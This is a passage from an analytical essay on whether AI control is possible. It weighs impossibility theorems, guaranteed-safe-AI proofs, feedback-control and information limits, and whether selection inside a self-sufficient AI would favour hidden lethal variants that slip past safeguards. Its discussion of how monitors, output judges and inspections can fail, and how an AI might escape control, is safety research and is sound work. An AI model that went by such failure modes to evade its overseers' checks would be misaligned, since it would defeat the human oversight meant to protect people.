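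Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey covers dozens of impossibility results and marks which ones have proofs. They class Alfonseca and colleagues' result as proved, but not the claim that an advanced AI's decisions are impossible to explain accurately and comprehensibly. They conclude that the limits of deduction rule out a 100% guarantee of safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". This supports the "no certainty" claim and leaves the "no ceiling" claim open. Yampolskiy tries to get from the first claim to the second by arguing that partial safety does not exist where extinction is possible. But a 1% chance of extinction over 500 years is very different from a 99% chance, even though neither is completely safe.

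Writers who start from these theorems give conflicting advice. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, recommends risk management, with monitoring and human oversight, instead of seeking perfect containment. ScienceBlog reports that Hector Zenil and colleagues, who also consider perfect alignment formally impossible, favour maintaining a diversity of AI systems. Landry would not build general AI at all. Undecidability proofs cannot settle which of them is right, because they don't show how often an AI would do harm.

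### Machines that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, and conclude that developers should make safety part of the design. They could start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which would yield infinitely many AIs that provably have it too. A later version appeared in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

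As its title suggests, the paper's main requirement is that the AI always halts. A neural network with a fixed number of layers meets this requirement because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If the input has L bits, someone could in principle test all 2^L possible inputs, so the problem is decidable. But an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, would require roughly 10^301 tests, which is far too many to run.

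Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the network's outputs. A "judge" function checks each output, and the system replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. This works however opaque the network is, as long as both the network and the judge always finish running. The judge is hard to write because it has to capture what people would accept.

An AI agent creates a further problem because it calls a network repeatedly and may never stop. A judge that examines outputs one at a time could approve a million small discharges into a river that are each harmless but together poison it. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps, and give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit. At a billion steps a second, the agent would take about 38 million years to reach that limit, so it could cause a catastrophe long before it had to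 stop. They acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make the agent aligned.

Gumbau Mezquita's paper is partly a reply to their work. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but objects that a self-modifying AI will not stay fixed, and that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations. He then proves a theorem about rules that turn each version of a program into the next. If such a rule would make some safe program unsafe, then under certain technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its safety status will stay the same in the next version. Gumbau Mezquita infers that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such systems would no longer be general.

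That inference is mistaken, as a small example shows. Let "safe" mean that a program gives an answer for every input, a property the paper itself uses as an illustration. Let the rule add 1 to every answer, except that where the old version answers 0, the new version runs for ever. A program that always answers 0 is safe now but unsafe after one update, so the theorem applies. But a program that always answers 1 will have successors that always answer 2, then 3, then 4. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that every version is safe. Designers who can choose both the first version and the rule for changing it have still more freedom. (An AI that reasons about its own successors faces a separate difficulty, which concerns whether it can trust its own proofs.)

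Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI, and so would need its own supervisor. Formal proof offers a way to avoid this endless chain of supervisors, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful but untrusted AI can search for the proof, and a short, simple program can check each step.

### What the proof leaves out

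*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a research programme called guaranteed safe AI, which applies this approach to whole systems. It uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof can establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. A proof that covered every way an AI might cause extinction would meet Ellen's demand for a valid statistical guarantee.

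The labor involved used to be a decisive objection to requiring proofs about software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. The project took around 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. By late 2026, AI systems could write computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, including results mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This should make proofs about software much less laborious and allow them to cover much larger programs. A policy of refusing unproved programs would then reject fewer safe ones merely because nobody had time to find a proof. Developers could reasonably demand proofs for the software around an AI, such as its output filter or the controls of a chemical plant. For the neural network itself, someone must first state precisely what the proof should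 establish.

Even with better ways to find proofs, we would still need to check that the specification is right and the world model is accurate. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same row of a memory chip could change the data in neighbouring rows. Proofs about software normally assume that memory changes only when a program writes to it. A program with no logical errors could therefore still fail because of an electrical effect that its proof did not cover.

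Landry and Ellen worry about this kind of effect on a much larger scale. To prove that a self-sufficient AI would not cause extinction, its designers would need a world model covering what its factories emit, how those substances move and react, what doses people can survive, and how people would respond. They could simplify the task by setting strict limits on temperature, oxygen and known poisons, but the proof would then cover only those dangers. Brcic and Yampolskiy make the general point that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world.

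According to TubeGraph's summary of a conversation between Landry and Jim Rutt, a podcaster and former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, Landry uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. The summary lists five things that he says nobody can always do: know a system's inputs, model its inner workings, predict its outputs, compare those outputs with a standard of safety, and constrain its behaviour. According to the summary, he bases these limits partly on physics, including quantum uncertainty and the time that information takes to travel.

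Rice's theorem mainly limits predictions of a program's outputs, and designers can avoid that limit by choosing a program they can analyse. Ellen conceded in a comment on *The Control Problem* that Landry's answers about the theorem "need more explanation". The limits on sensing and constraining the physical world are harder to avoid, since no choice of program removes them. Whether these limits make an AI unsafe depends on how precisely it must measure and correct its effects to keep people alive.

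## Chaos, prediction and the limits of feedback control

In feedback control, a controller repeatedly measures a system and acts to reduce any departure from a chosen state. A thermostat does this by measuring a room's temperature, comparing it with a setting, and switching the heating on or off. To keep people alive, a self-sufficient AI would have to control the side effects of its own mines, factories and power stations in a similar way. Landry and Ellen argue that no AI could do this well enough. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback control, has exact results on how much information a controller needs, and these can be used to test parts of their argument.

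### The five-step loop

In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen divides control into five steps that a controller must keep repeating:

1. Detect: take in signals from the environment and from the AI's own hardware.
2. Model: build a description of the environment from those signals.
3. Simulate: work out how effects will spread through the modelled environment.
4. Compare: check the simulated effects against the conditions people need.
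5. Correct: act on the environment to cancel the harmful effects.

Ellen argues that every step of feedback control falls short. Sensors cannot capture the world in microscopic detail, a model must fit in limited storage, and a simulation leaves out most of what happens simultaneously in the real world. The larger the system, the harder it is to define what counts as an error, and the controller's actions are a tiny part of what affects the environment. According to Ellen, these shortfalls multiply from one step to the next, and more harmful effects escape correction over time.

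If each of the loop's five steps deals successfully with 90% of the effects that reach it, the whole loop corrects 0.9⁵, or 59%, and misses 41%. Even at 99% a step, it misses about 5%. These figures describe a single pass, but a controller makes many. If the misses are random, only about one effect in 7,500 would escape ten passes in a row at 90% a step. If the misses are systematic, for instance because no sensor responds to a certain chemical, every pass will miss the same effects. The gap therefore widens over time only if the loop keeps missing the same effects, or if effects grow faster than the loop removes them.

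Most side effects are also harmless, so the share that escapes is a poor measure of the danger. Safety depends on whether the control possible exceeds the control necessary, and Ellen has several reasons for thinking it does not.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Ellen's first reason is that noise too small for any sensor to detect can grow into large effects. This happens in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow exponentially. Take two copies of such a system whose starting states differ by a very small amount δ₀. After a time t, the difference between them is roughly

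δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run average rate at which very small differences grow. A bounded system is chaotic if λ is greater than zero. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006), a Scholarpedia article, explains that the exponent is the usual measure of the "butterfly effect".

A forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

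T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because the length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, every tenfold improvement in accuracy extends the forecast by the same amount of time. If errors double every two days, a thousandfold improvement allows for about ten more doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and extends the forecast by about 20 days. A millionfold improvement extends it by about 40 days. Extending it by a year would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate, which no AI will ever have.

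*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a case where physics limits prediction. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. A small difference in where the ball hits a disk's curved edge changes the angle at which it leaves, so the possible paths spread apart before the next bounce. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from setting up the shot much more precisely, so even a perfect simulation could not predict the ball's path any further.

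Heninger's essay and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* use such limits to argue that even a superintelligent AI would have bounded abilities. Ellen concludes from the same mathematics that an AI could not foresee its own side effects well enough to keep people alive.

### Computation, delay and the regress of controllers

The only way to learn what a good cryptographic hash function will output is to run it. Ellen calls a program "hashy" to the extent that it shares this property, and argues that an AI able to adapt to a messy world must be fairly hashy. The AI also keeps taking in data that nobody could have computed beforehand, so a controller cannot work out in advance everything the AI will learn. This obstacle can affect a single program that its designers know well, unlike undecidability, which concerns all programs at once.

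But an output can be unpredictable in detail and still have predictable limits. Nobody can guess what the hash function SHA-256 will return for a new input, but the output is always 256 bits long. Controlling an AI requires knowing whether its effects will stay within safe limits, which may be much easier than predicting the effects themselves.

Delay is another problem. Ellen points out that inspecting new code takes many operations, and that its effects may spread too far to contain before the inspection ends. Pausing the code during inspection only partly solves this, because some effects appear only when it runs.

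Ellen also describes a regress like Gumbau Mezquita's endless chain of supervisors. To keep up with a self-sufficient AI, a controller would have to keep learning and maintain itself, so it would become a self-sufficient AI that needs its own controller. This follows only if a controller must be as general as the thing it controls. A relief valve stops a boiler from bursting, although it is far simpler than the boiler and contains no model of the fire. Ellen would answer that no collection of valves can cover every way a whole industrial economy might poison its surroundings. That may be right, but then the argument depends on how complicated the necessary control is, and the regress adds nothing to it.

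### The prediction problem

Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that prediction is more fundamental to AI safety than alignment. In an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, they define the prediction problem as finding a way to tell whether running an AI will lead to outcomes in some target set, such as those in which humanity survives.

A natural objection is that one can know where an intelligent system's actions will lead without predicting the actions themselves. A spectator cannot foresee the next move of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, but can still expect it to win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this assumes knowledge of the system's goals. If a goal is just a summary of what a system tends to do, one must predict its behaviour to know its goal. If training instils the goal, nobody can be sure which goal it instilled. A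 robot trained to find a red square in a maze might have learned to seek red floors, and start painting the ground once it has access to paint. They grant that writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but regard this as a fantasy for the kind of AI that developers are building.

Their main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because the result depends on actually weighing the reasons.
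2. If there were a method for predicting whether an AI's decisions are safe, it would have to be simpler than the AI, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and learn the relevant results without deliberating.
3. Therefore no such method exists.

The first premise is plausible if it means a system cannot know exactly what it will decide. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that a system cannot even know that its decision will fall within certain limits. This claim is false in simple cases. A chess program cannot tell which move it will choose until it has searched, but its designers can prove that the move will be legal.

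Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that people often predict their own decisions with high probability, for example that they will not have ice cream for dinner. The argument rules out only certainty, and they acknowledge that it "remains silent" on methods that give probabilities. It therefore supports the "no certainty" claim but not the "no ceiling" claim.

They still doubt that probabilistic methods will succeed, because no one knows how to prove the margin of error for the kinds of AI likely to become general. They also cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, published in 1970, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for a general AI would then be as complex and as dangerous as the AI. But Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest of the best possible regulators chooses its action as a function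 of the system's state, and one action may serve for many states. The point about margins of error is stronger, and tests on today's AI systems do not answer it, because a self-sufficient AI would meet untested conditions.

### Holding an unstable system steady

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that control does not require long-range prediction. A cyclist cannot forecast the next hour's wobbles but can correct each one as it comes. In the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one commenter argued that speed, foresight and force can substitute for one another, so a controller that reacts very quickly can manage with poor forecasts and gentle corrections. The commenter gave the example of the tokamak, a fusion machine in which fast but rather unintelligent control systems confine an unstable plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

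Heninger noted that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that return it, avoiding the disks where its motion is chaotic. A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argued that an aligned AI would choose plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. For instance, a self-sufficient AI might seal its chemical plants so that it never had to predict where their fumes would go.

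A system with one variable shows how repeated correction works. Let xₙ be the deviation from the desired state at step n. Left alone, it grows by a factor a at each step. A random disturbance zₙ, never larger than B in either direction, is added each time, and the controller subtracts a correction uₙ:

xₙ₊₁ = axₙ + zₙ − uₙ

With a = 1.5 and no correction, a deviation of 1 grows to about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 100 steps. Now suppose that the controller receives only one bit of information at each step, which tells it whether x is positive or negative. It also keeps a number C that x cannot exceed in size. If x is positive, ax lies between 0 and aC, so the controller subtracts half of that range, aC/2. If x is negative, it adds the same amount. Either way, the new deviation is at most

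(a/2)C + B

and this becomes the next value of C. If a is less than 2, repeating the procedure brings C towards B/(1 − a/2). With a = 1.5 and B = 1, the limit is 4. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, describe this scheme, which keeps the deviation bounded for ever. The controller never measures the size of the deviation and never looks more than one step ahead.

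The bound grows rapidly as a approaches 2. It is 20 at a = 1.9 and 200 at a = 1.99, and at a = 2 one bit per step is no longer enough. The guarantee that x stays bounded for ever also requires the disturbances to have a maximum size. If rare shocks can be arbitrarily large, one eventually pushes x beyond C and the simple scheme fails. Kostina and colleagues add an occasional test of whether x has escaped. If it has, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds x, then brings it back. This keeps the typical size of the deviation bounded, but it cannot prevent occasional large excursions.

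### How much information control requires

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose that the controller knows x to within an interval of width w. After one step the interval has stretched to aw. A message of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, which cuts the remaining uncertainty to aw/2^R. To stop it from growing in the presence of disturbances, 2^R must be greater than a, so the controller needs

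R > log₂ a

bits per step on average. This is the data-rate theorem. With a = 1.5, the requirement is about 0.58 bits. In a linear system with several variables, the theorem adds up the requirements for every direction in which deviations grow, while directions in which they shrink cost nothing. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, trace the result to work by Wong and Brockett and by Baillieul, and list many later versions for noisy and nonlinear systems.

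The theorem explains how control can succeed where prediction fails. If errors double every two days, predicting the system 500 years ahead requires an initial measurement accurate to about 91,000 bits. About 123 bits would give the width of the observable universe to the nearest atom. Controlling the system for 500 years requires roughly the same total information, but the controller can receive it gradually, at half a bit a day.

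Ashby had described a similar limit in 1956, which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose a system can suffer D different disturbances, its regulator has R possible responses, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Each outcome can then result from at most R of the disturbances, so there must be at least D/R outcomes. With 100 disturbances and 20 responses, there must be at least five outcomes, so the regulator will sometimes fail if only one is acceptable.

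An AI's possible effects vastly outnumber the signals its controller could send, but the law supports Ellen less strongly than this suggests, because it assumes that every disturbance needs its own response. If people can survive a million different disturbances with no response, the controller needs no variety to deal with them.

### Small nudges to chaotic systems

Chaos can even allow control with smaller adjustments. A chaotic system typically passes close to many repeating cycles, but they are all unstable, so it soon drifts away from each. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to hold such a system on one of these cycles. The controller waits until the system comes near the chosen cycle, then changes an adjustable setting just enough to bring the system back towards the cycle, and repeats this as needed. The method can work from a record of measurements, so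 the designer does not need the system's equations beforehand. Experimenters used it to control a physical system later the same year.

A simple formula shows how small the nudges can be. Each new value of x is rx(1 − x), which gives chaotic behaviour at r = 3.9. The controller's target is about 0.7436, where x stays constant, but any small deviation from it grows by a factor of 1.9 at each step. Changing r shifts the next value of x by about 0.19 times the change, so the controller must change r by about ten times the deviation to cancel it. Once x comes within 0.005 of the target, changing r by no more than 0.05, or about 1.3%, can hold it there.

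Before the nudges can begin, x has to come close to the target by chance, which takes on the order of a hundred steps. Ott and colleagues identify this waiting time and the effect of noise as the method's important issues, since a large enough shock pushes x away from the target and the wait starts again. A factory process can often tolerate an interval of chaos, but people could not survive one in which the air became unbreathable. The method is evidence that unpredictability does not prevent control, but it does not show how to manage a planet.

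### A common scale for control

This branch of mathematics supplies the common scale that Ellen's comparison of control necessary and control possible has lacked. Let Q be the set of states of the world in which people can survive. Count the smallest number of different sequences of actions, r(τ), that would be enough to keep the world inside Q for a time τ, whatever state in Q it started from. The control necessary is then

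h(Q) = lim (1/τ) log₂ r(τ) as τ → ∞

which Kawan and Yüksel call the invariance entropy. It is measured in bits per unit of time. If one fixed routine would work from every starting point, r is always 1 and h is 0. The control possible is C, the rate at which information gets all the way from the sensors to useful action. Ellen's claim that control must fall short becomes the claim that h(Q) is greater than C.

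This would be the kind of limit Landry and Ellen are looking for, since *Limits to Control* counts a limit as fundamental only if it comes from physics or from the signalling of information, not from practical obstacles. Besides information, the AI must have actions strong enough to keep the world in Q.

h(Q) depends on which set has to be preserved. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) shows that, for a class of chaotic systems, the necessary information is at least the total instability minus the part that never leads out of the set. If the chaotic motion attracts nearby states and stays inside the set by itself, the controller can need no information, even though the system remains unpredictable forever.

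The air in a room contains more than 10²⁶ molecules, whose collisions amplify small differences very quickly. Tracking them all is impossible, but almost none of that chaos affects whether someone in the room can breathe. Similarly, a self-sufficient AI would need to keep temperature, oxygen, food, water and poisons within the ranges people can tolerate, but it would not have to foresee every effect of every chip and pump.

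Even a demanding version of that task might require little information. Suppose that survival depended on 1,000 quantities in each of a million regions, and that deviations in all of them doubled every day. The data-rate theorem would then put the minimum at a billion bits a day, or about 12,000 bits a second, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry. Interactions between the quantities, nonlinear effects and poor models could make the real requirement much higher. Still, the calculation makes it unlikely that the AI would fail for lack of raw information. Nobody has calculated h(Q) for an Earth run by machines, so Ellen's inequality remains a conjecture.

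### Where feedback can still fail

Slow correction is dangerous even when information is plentiful. In the one-variable system, if the controller measures x perfectly but receives each measurement several steps late, disturbances grow before it can correct them. With a = 1.5 and B = 1, the largest possible deviation is 1 with no delay, about 21 with a delay of five steps, and about 171 with a delay of ten. The deviation stays bounded in all three cases, but if people can survive only deviations up to 100, the ten-step delay can kill them.

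Prediction can make up for some delay. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapted the method of small nudges to systems that move as fast as the controller can act, by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. But a longer delay requires a longer forecast, and chaos limits how far ahead a forecast can reach.

People would be especially slow at controlling a fast AI. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* compares them to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed. A problem that doubled every week by the company's clock would grow about 140-fold during one of the executive's days. An AI that controlled its own effects would not have this handicap, but however fast it ran, it would still have to wait for evidence from slow processes, such as a chemical that takes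 thirty years to cause cancer.

Some harms cannot be undone once they pass a threshold. If an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor of a at each step and the controller can correct it by at most U, then a deviation larger than U/(a − 1) will keep growing whatever the controller does, even without further disturbances. With a = 1.5 and U = 10, the threshold is 20. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, found in an economic model that short-range forecasts can matter much more than long-range ones, but the planners in their model can keep adjusting their decisions. Farmers choosing a crop for the season have only one chance and need reliable information in advance, as a summary by the American Economic Association explains. A self-sufficient AI could keep adjusting its decisions, as the planners do, until it neared the threshold. After that, it would have only one chance and would need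 reliable information in advance, as the farmers do.

Rare failures of communication make thresholds more dangerous. Suppose that x doubles at each step while the controller has wrong information, and that the error has a one in four chance of persisting after each such step. The chance of a deviation larger than m then falls only as 1/m². In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter prove that over a broad class of noisy channels, no controller of an unstable process can do better than a power law of this general kind. If the chance of exceeding a safety margin of m times the typical deviation were 1/m² a year, keeping the yearly risk to one in 50,000 would require m to be about 224, compared with 4.3 if deviations followed a bell curve.

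The most serious gap is an instability that nobody has identified. If some quantity is growing and no sensor responds to it, more data about everything else may not help. Controllers can cope with some kinds of uncertainty about a system. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that when a system's properties are known only to lie within certain ranges, the information needed to stabilize it depends on how wide those ranges are. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a finite number of bits can be enough even when the growth factor varies at random and has no upper limit. In both cases, though, the designer already knows which quantity to monitor.

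Manufacturers released chlorofluorocarbons for more than forty years before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that these gases would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. This was early enough to avoid the worst because the damage was gradual and scientists could measure it before it became catastrophic.

An AI that cared about people could also detect dangers it had not thought of by monitoring people's health. Any condition that was slowly killing them would show up in illness and deaths, even if its cause was unknown. This safeguard fails if the harm is hidden until it is too late to reverse, as with a poison that accumulates harmlessly for decades and then becomes lethal everywhere at once. If unforeseen effects arose at random, very few might follow this pattern. Landry and Ellen do not think they would be random, because the effects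 that go uncorrected are the ones that persist and spread.

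## Whether natural selection would act inside an AI system

Natural selection does not require genes or living things. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for it: the members of a population differ (variation), some of these differences affect how well they survive or reproduce (differential success), and offspring tend to resemble their parents (retention, or heredity). If the parts and programs of an AI met these conditions, selection would act on the side effects that were not corrected.

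### One AI as a population

Ellen argues in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* that even a single dominant AI would evolve. Its mines, chip factories and data centres would contain a vast number of parts, with slight differences in their hardware and software. The AI would have to keep making new parts as old ones wore out. Ellen uses "code" to mean any stable arrangement that affects the world, including the shape of a circuit. Some code would be better than other code at keeping its hardware in service or at getting copied into new hardware. Ellen says that anyone who denies that evolution would occur must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever gives any advantage.

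Variation and differential success are safe premises, since it would be absurd to assume otherwise. Retention is less certain, because chips do not reproduce. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 parts a year from a fixed design, and by accident 10% of them last ten years while the rest last five. The durable parts will come to make up 18% of those in service, and their share will then stop rising, because the factory still produces them at the same rate. If the factory instead copies whatever parts are in service, including their flaws, the ratio of durable parts to ordinary ones will double with every round of replacement, and after ten rounds 99% of the parts will be durable.

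Ellen could reply that in a self-sufficient AI, machines make the machines, so a worn mould passes its flaws to everything it shapes. This is true, but the flaws will last for many generations only if the AI also copies new moulds from worn ones. If it makes each new mould from a stored design, it stops passing on the flaws when it replaces the worn mould.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes a centralised AI that does not reproduce as a case of "persistence without descent". Rainey explains that such an AI can build up improvements through retraining and updates, but that this is not Darwinian change. He is describing whole AI systems, so selection might still act among their parts. Parts of some organisms have become evolving lineages of their own. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish, cancers have spread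 beyond the animal in which they arose, passing from host to host for many generations.

### An AI with no rivals

A commenter on Ellen's post objected that selection requires systems that die out because they cannot compete. The commenter argued that a superintelligent AI would be under no threat, so it could update its predictions about the world without changing its priorities, and expected any change to be deliberate. Ellen answered that a "single superintelligence" is a changing population of nested parts, and that no controller could find and correct every variant that spreads among them.

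Ellen is right that evolution inside an AI does not require outside rivals. A person living in complete safety can still get cancer, because cells that divide faster than their neighbours leave more descendants. But bodies suppress this selection very effectively, for instance by making damaged cells destroy themselves. Large whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people, and some live much longer, yet they do not get anywhere near a thousand times as much cancer.

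Ellen replies that evolution strengthens the body's defences because they help people survive and have children, but would weaken a safeguard that protected people at the machines' expense. Ellen compares such a safeguard to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove the safeguard. That could happen if parts with weaker safeguards were copied more often, but not if the AI scrapped every part whose safeguard had weakened, because those parts would leave no copies. Many safeguards would also benefit the AI, since rogue code that disrupted its factories would threaten the AI's survival.

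### What safeguards leave behind

Any safeguard will remove the harmful variants it can detect and leave those it cannot. Ellen concludes that "evolution selects for the uncorrectable human-lethal effects". *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a 2026 article from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, similarly claims that if AIs reproduce and people do not control their reproduction perfectly, selection will be strongest for traits that help the AIs escape control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

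Suppose that an AI's parts contain 1,000 harmful variants and its inspectors can recognise 990 of them. Each inspection removes 99% of the recognisable ones. After one inspection, about 20 harmful variants remain, half of them unrecognisable. After a second, about ten remain, nearly all of them unrecognisable. The AI is now much safer, but if the ten survivors increased by 5% a year, there would be 1,000 again in less than a century.

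The argument is weakest in its claim that hidden lethal variants would multiply. Bacteria facing an antibiotic that kills their kind must evolve resistance or die out, but a machine part can pass inspection either by hiding that it is lethal or by being harmless. Inspection therefore favors hidden lethal variants over detectable ones, but not over harmless ones. For the lethal variants to take over, whatever makes them lethal must also help them last or spread. Ellen argues that it would, because machines and people need different physical conditions.

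Pest control offers some evidence of how well imperfect safeguards can work. *Evolutionary biology and genetic techniques for insect control*, a review, concludes that insects will inevitably evolve resistance to every kind of control, but that people can greatly reduce the damage by using several methods at once. As with other safeguards, combining methods helps less if they share a weakness, such as when a single trait lets a variant evade them all.

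### The strength and direction of selection

Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's average. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that the offspring inherit. The response, R, is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next.

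Suppose an AI runs 1,000 factories, which each release an average of 100 tonnes of a poison a year. It models its new factories on the cheapest existing ones, which release an average of 104 tonnes, so S is 4. If the new factories inherit half of this difference (h² = 0.5), R is 2 and the average rises to 102 tonnes. At that rate, average emissions would double in 50 rounds. If the AI built every factory from one fixed plan, h² would be 0 and average emissions would stay the same, however much cheaper the dirty factories were. If it used the cleanest factories as models, and these averaged 96 tonnes, S would be −4 and average emissions would fall.

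Some factories have an advantage in each of these cases, so proving that some variants must have an advantage does not establish how strong selection will be or whether it will make the AI more dangerous. An advantage can also be too small to matter. In a population of a million, chance has more effect than any advantage much smaller than one in a million.

A breeder can breed the same population for opposite traits. In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began breeding one line of maize for more oil and another for less, starting from plants whose kernels contained about 5% oil. After about 90 generations, kernels contained about 20% oil in the high-oil line and less than 1% in the low-oil line.

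The environment can also reverse the direction of selection. In an experiment Caltech described, researchers evolved 40 pairs of digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. One member of each pair evolved at a low mutation rate and the other at a high one. In 12 pairs, the program from the low-mutation environment copied itself 1.5 times as fast as its partner. When these pairs competed, the faster program won at low mutation rates, but the slower one won at high rates because mutations damaged it less.

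Ellen's argument is strongest for effects that the AI does not measure. If no sensor detects the poison, the AI cannot choose clean factories as models, and nothing counters the cost advantage of the dirty ones. Properties can also be linked, so that choosing factories for one changes another. An AI that bred for cheap chips might get poisonous ones without selecting for poison. Directed breeding therefore protects well against known dangers but much less well against unknown ones.

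### How fast a variant could spread

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that natural selection is slow enough for anyone to calculate how slow. A variant with an advantage s leaves 1 + s times as many copies per generation as its rivals. It needs roughly ln(N)/s generations to become common in a population of size N, and about as long again to replace the last of its rivals. The total is

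generations = 2 ln(N)/s

A variant with a 3% advantage would take 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Population size matters little, since raising it to 500,000 increases the time only to 875 generations. A new variant with this advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading, because bad luck usually eliminates it while it is still rare.

The time this takes depends mainly on how often the population renews itself. The table gives the results for a population of 100,000.

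| Time per generation | 3% advantage | 0.1% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 32 days | 2.6 years |
| Three weeks | 44 years | 1,300 years |
| Three years | 2,300 years | 69,000 years |

Software that copied itself every hour could therefore change completely within about a month, while hardware that the AI replaced every three years would take more than 2,000 years. A variant would need an advantage of about 14% to spread through such hardware in 500 years. Making the Earth uninhabitable would presumably take many such changes, though several could spread at the same time.

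Ellen has three objections to using Yudkowsky's figures for machines. The first is that code can pass between existing machines without a new generation of hardware, as some genes pass between bacteria. Ellen calls this horizontal transfer. It is a good reason to use the hourly figure for software, but it does not speed up changes to the physical shape of a chip.

Ellen also objects that evolution can reuse functions that already work instead of building each new one from random errors. For example, the parasite *Toxoplasma* alters a rat's brain so that the rat is drawn to the smell of cats, and a cat that eats the rat becomes the parasite's next host. The parasite uses the rat's legs to reach the cat, so it doesn't need to evolve its own. Inside an AI, learning would also keep producing new code far better than random. This could enormously shorten the wait for useful variants, although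 a variant with a 3% advantage would still take just as long to spread.

The remaining objection is that no variant has a stable advantage. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease, and the protection is worth little where there is no malaria. Ellen is right that advantages are unstable, and this often slows evolution. A variant that gains 3% in one generation and loses 3% in the next ends with slightly fewer copies than it started with, since 1.03 × 0.97 is just below 1. But a rare disaster that kills everything without a certain variant can make that variant universal at once.

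Two other factors favour the people trying to keep an AI safe. First, software changes can spread within hours, but an AI can check its software against a stored master copy and send out corrections just as fast. Physical variation in hardware is harder to check, but it spreads more slowly. Second, selection can act only on differences that have already affected success. If a variant's advantage takes a year to appear, copying the variant every hour instead of once a year will not make selection 8,760 times as fast.

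In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), Ellen warns against assuming that a clever controller must beat a "dumber" process such as evolution. A controller acts only through the signals it computes, while evolution acts through every physical interaction between the parts and their surroundings. Evolution therefore has more ways to act, but the speed of a given change still depends on the trait's heritability (h²), the selection differential (S) and the length of a generation.

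### The estimate of 500 years

Ellen gives four reasons for expecting machine evolution to kill everyone within centuries, as Landry predicts:

- A self-sufficient AI would start with abilities taken from people, including ways of killing on a large scale.
- Machines can copy software in milliseconds, while people take hours to pass on ideas. They could also reproduce hardware in weeks, while people take decades to raise a new generation.
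- Hardware learns and acts faster than human bodies, so its effects on the world would grow faster.
- The present world suits people fairly well but is far from ideal for machines, so machine evolution would change it in larger steps.

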